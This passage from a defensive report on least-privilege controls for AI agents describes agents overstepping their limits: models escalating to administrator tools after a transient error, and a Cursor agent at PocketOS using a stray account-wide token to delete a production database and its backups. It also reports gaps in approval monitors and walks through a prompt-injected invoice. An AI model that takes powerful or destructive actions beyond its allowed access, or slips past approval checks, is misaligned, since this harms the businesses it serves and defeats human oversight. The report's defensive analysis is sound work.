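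In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model used as an illustration, first called the ordinary enrolment tool, which returned a message to retry because the service was briefly unreachable. The model instead switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed all enrolment checks, although two other ordinary tools were still available. In the test, every ordinary tool failed on its first call and worked on its second, so one retry would have been enough.

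Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool when a suitable limited one was still available. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In business scenarios, which include finance and are closest to accounts payable, rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B.

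The better models chose powerful tools more often after failures. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. The 35 cases are less alarming than they seem, since a person who had seen two tools fail might also choose the administrator's. Still, error messages are common, and they aren't evidence that the agent should have more power.

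The default instructions didn't ask the agents to prefer limited tools, and the tool descriptions avoided words such as "dangerous", so the test measured how models choose tools when they aren't prompted to be cautious. When Yang and colleagues told the agents to use the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating, the rates fell, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help either. One such method cut a model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because enrolling a student is a harmless request. The model shouldn't refuse it, but has to learn to be careful about how it carries out the request.

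Yang and colleagues then trained three small models to try limited tools before powerful ones. The models first imitated good examples and then practised with rewards. A model earned 1 point for finishing with limited tools and 0.3 for using a powerful tool after trying all the limited ones, but lost 1 point for using a powerful tool too early. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used too much power fell from 64.9% to 27.02%, with little loss of general ability. However, the practice scenarios closely resembled the test.

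### Measuring how much power a task needs

Real tools are often not interchangeable, so an agent that pays a bill has to use a tool that can pay. In August 2026, Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, therefore compared an agent's actions with what each task required. They scored authority from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, opening secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. For each dimension:

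excess = max(highest level the agent reached − level the task needs, 0)

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has to list the invoices due on Friday. The task needs a score of 0 for changing data and 0.3 for secrets, because the ledger is confidential. If the agent also opens the payroll accounts and scores 0.8 for secrets, the excess is 0.5. Changing no data doesn't offset this, because the formula treats each dimension separately. Software scored each action both before it ran and from its actual effects, so a forbidden attempt counted even if the environment blocked it.

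Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. "Safe success", which means finishing the task with adequate evidence and no excess authority, rose from 64.36% to 98.48% of attempts. Most of the gain came from finishing more tasks. The trained model had 988 more safe successes than the original, while cases in which it finished the task with excess authority fell by only 109, from 4.56% to 0.79% of attempts.

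The result also comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.63%, the other two about 86%, and the untrained model 61.65%. Removing the least-privilege reminders from the instructions barely changed safe success for either the trained or the untrained model.

The training didn't carry over well to unfamiliar tools. On the 544 scenarios from Yang and colleagues, the original model chose too much power in 45.2% of cases and the trained one in 45.0%. Instructions to use less power lowered these rates to 41.2% and 37.9%. Further training on 200 tasks in the style of that test and 200 old ones lowered the trained model's rate to 38.05% without the instructions and 26.65% with them.

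Stronger models don't seem to have solved the problem. Tu and Tu cite FORTIS, a test of ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that also found substantial over-privilege. Training helps because it leaves the runtime fewer bad calls to catch. But a company that rents its model usually can't change how it was trained, and an error rate above 1% would be far too high if training were the only control between a mailbox and a bank account.

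### Rules that the model cannot waive

Under mandatory access control, a system enforces central rules on every program, whatever the program or its user would prefer. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, published in January, applied this idea to agents in a framework called SEAgent. It works as follows:

1. Someone labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private.
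2. As the agent works, the framework draws a graph of which tools have passed information to the agent and which tools the agent then calls.
3. Before a call runs, it looks for a rule that matches the path leading to that call.
4. The matching rule allows the call, denies it or asks the user.

One rule denies any moderately or highly sensitive write that follows a read of untrusted outside material. The model's reasons for the write don't affect the decision, so an email that persuades the model to attempt the write can't get it past the rule. The rule follows *Agentao* in having the model propose actions and the host authorise them, but the host also considers what the agent has already read.

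On AgentDojo, the set of prompt-injection tests described earlier, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against an agent protected by SEAgent. In a separate test of ordinary work, SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools, and raised them on 5.13% of tasks with three or more, which was only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which carried an untrusted label, before recording health data or booking an appointment. Checking the rules took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

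In accounts payable, the rule on untrusted material would block every payment, as would the strict information-flow rules described earlier. The company would have to change "deny" to "ask", and its safety would again depend on whoever answers the request. Ji and colleagues let that person choose "always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception. A clerk who chose it once to save time would waive the rule for every later invoice that took the same path.

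The framework also assumes that tools come from a trusted source and have correct labels, and that agents don't exceed their privileges unless an attacker prompts them. This section gives reasons to doubt these assumptions. For example, Yang and colleagues found agents exceeding their privileges after an ordinary error message. If no rule matches a call, the framework allows it. For a payment tool, blocking such calls would be safer, because if someone forgot to write a rule, the payment would be stopped instead of released.

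### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company had Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, do a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing.

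The agent decided to delete something and looked for a token that would let it. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, which hosted its data, but the token was valid for everything PocketOS could do there, including deleting stored data. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who wrote that Railway had not warned the company about this and that PocketOS would otherwise never have stored the token.

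The deletion took a single call. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, reproduces it as a short command containing the token and an instruction to delete one storage volume. That volume held the live database and its backups, so the call deleted both. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reported that the newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old, and that after 30 hours Railway had not told him whether it could recover the rest.

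Reports differ on whether the data were lost, mainly because they date from different days. Crane's first account describes what PocketOS could restore by itself. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway, the hosting company, had recovered the data, "apparently in full", and had told Crane so. The database seems to have survived, but only because Railway could retrieve data that PocketOS couldn't.

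Railway then applied a 48-hour soft delete across its API, which keeps data for 48 hours after an instruction to delete it so that the customer can reverse the decision. Plushcap's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of Railway's account, adds that the agent had used an old access point and a token covering the whole account, and that Railway wanted to make the choice of a token's scope clearer. This suggests PocketOS could have created a narrower token, though perhaps not easily.

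A label would not have helped, because the agent typed a general-purpose command and there was no "delete volume" tool to label. A login that worked only in the staging environment would not have been enough either, because the agent used a credential it had found elsewhere. Limiting the token to web domains would have stopped the deletion at Railway, as would keeping the token out of any file the agent could open. Backups on a separate system would have limited the damage, and the soft delete would have made the deletion easy to reverse.

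An auditor should therefore list every credential on the machines an agent can reach as well as those its tools are meant to use.

### What human approval adds

A rule that requires a person's approval works only if that person is paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. In Anthropic's study of agent use, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

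Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, while The Decoder wrote that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and some stopped the agent because it was slow. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions users prevented.

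Watching and interrupting may suit programming, where users can often undo a change. A payment needs a decision before the bank accepts it.

People may approve actions too readily even when the software asks for permission. Tu and Tu cite a finding by Anthropic that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because 93% or more of the proposed actions may have been fine. To judge how well users review prompts, we would need to know how many of the bad proposals they rejected.

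A company can measure this with its own clerk. Suppose 50 of its 10,000 payments a year are wrong. A clerk who approved everything would make the right decision 99.5% of the time and catch nothing. The company could add 100 false drafts to her queue over the year, with altered amounts or mismatched orders, and mark them so that no software would pay them. If she rejected 80, her true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. At the $5,000 per error assumed earlier, an 80% detection rate leaves an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The test would not cover attacks that nobody at the company had thought to imitate.

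A model can also approve an agent's actions. Anthropic built such a system for Claude Code, and Tu and Tu report that it missed 17% of a selected set of 52 actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. In a separate stress test by other researchers, it missed up to 81%, and 36.8% of the actions were never submitted to it. An agent can make the same change by editing a file or running a command, and such a system may check only the command. These were deliberately hard cases, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. For payments, the company can keep the agent from bypassing the check by leaving only one route to the bank.

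### A permission set for the accounts-payable agent

The permission set below combines these limits. It relies most on the runtime and the credentials. All the amounts are invented.

The earlier separation between drafting and posting ledger entries now also applies to messages and payments, so the agent's calls to these three tools only create drafts. Only the release program, a small program without a language model, has the credentials to post entries, send messages and make payments. It runs on a separate machine and acts only on drafts that meet the conditions in the table.

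Each run also handles only one invoice. Before the run starts, ordinary software matches the sender's address to a supplier and passes only that message to the model, or sends the invoice to a clerk if the address is unknown. The model begins each run with an empty context, so text in one invoice can't affect how it handles the next.

| Tool | Credential | Allowed target | Cap | Approval | Undo method | Who writes the log |
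|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Read-only, invoice mailbox | The message for this run | One message | None | None needed, but a leaked secret stays leaked | Runtime |
| `read_ledger` | Read-only, supplier records, no payroll | The supplier matched to this run | 20 lookups | None | None needed, but a leaked secret stays leaked | Runtime and accounting system |
| `append_run_log` | Can add lines but not change or delete them | The agent's own log | 20 lines | None | Add a correcting line | Agent, with a separate record by the runtime |
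| `post_journal_entry` | Can save drafts but not post them | Payables and expense accounts, open month only | 10,000 euros | Clerk | Delete the draft, or post a correcting entry later | Runtime and accounting system, naming agent and clerk |
| `email_supplier` | Can save drafts but not send them | The address on file for this supplier | One message | None for a fixed template, clerk for anything else | Delete the draft, or send a correction later | Runtime and release program |
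| `send_payment` | Can save drafts, no access to the bank | The account on file for this supplier | 10,000 euros, and no more than the supplier's open orders | Clerk | Cancel overnight, then ask the bank or the supplier | Runtime, release program and bank |

The clerk sees the invoice, the purchase order, the draft entry and the draft payment on one screen, which shows plain text and loads no images. She makes one decision for the whole invoice, although handling it takes five writes. If anyone changes a draft after she approves it, the release program rejects it.

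The release program holds each approved payment overnight and gives the bank an idempotency key based on the invoice number. When the bank confirms the payment, the program itself posts the ledger entry that closes the invoice and notifies the supplier. An agent therefore cannot stop after paying and leave the invoice open, and the supplier hears of a payment only after it has happened.

The release program is now the most attractive target, since whoever controls it can pay anyone. The company therefore has the bank limit the program's login to 250,000 euros a day, somewhat more than the 192,000 euros total for 40 payments of 4,800 euros. If a thief took over the program and a clerk checked the bank statement every evening, the worst loss would be 250,000 euros. That is a lot of money, but the program is short, does the same thing every time, and never reads an invoice.

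Invoices above 10,000 euros go to a person, who enters and pays them without the agent. The company could raise the cap after the test with false drafts has shown how well its clerk catches errors.

### A hostile invoice

Suppose an attacker has taken over the packaging supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice for 4,800 euros that matches an open order. The invoice contains a list of instructions in small print. Assume the model follows all of them.

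1. It tries to look up what other suppliers charge. The runtime refuses, because this run may open only the records of supplier 311. Those records are now in the model's context, but the attacker can probably find most of the same information in the mailbox he controls.
2. It tries to email the prices to an outside address. The tool takes no address, and the runtime fills in the one on file. A message outside the fixed template waits for the clerk. The address on file is the stolen mailbox, however, so if she approves the message, the attacker gets whatever it contains.
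3. It writes in its log that supplier 311 has changed banks. This succeeds, since the agent may add lines. No program or agent acts on the log, so the lie can do harm only if an employee believes it.
4. It drafts a ledger entry for 48,000 euros. The runtime rejects the draft because of the 10,000-euro cap. If the attacker asks for 9,900 instead, the draft gets through to the clerk, who sees it beside an order for 4,800.
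5. It tries to pay the attacker's account. `send_payment` accepts no account number, so the draft names the account on file, which belongs to the real supplier.
6. It drafts the payment ten times. The drafts share one invoice number and therefore one idempotency key, and the open order covers only one payment anyway.
7. It looks for a stronger credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. It has no shell and can't open files, and the bank credential is on another machine.

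The clerk may well approve the remaining draft, since the amount, the order and the supplier all match. The company then pays the real supplier 4,800 euros for an invoice it never sent. The company can probably get the money back or set it against the real invoice. When that invoice arrives, the cap on open orders stops a second payment, and someone has to work out what happened. If the supplier were dishonest and had delivered nothing, the company might lose the 4,800 euros. A delivery record on the clerk's screen would prevent that, but none of the six tools provides one.

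The attacker could also bypass the agent by emailing the clerk from the stolen mailbox and asking her to update the supplier's bank details. Unless she checks by calling the number the company already had, she will replace the supplier's account with his, and the runtime will fill in his account on every payment until the real supplier complains.
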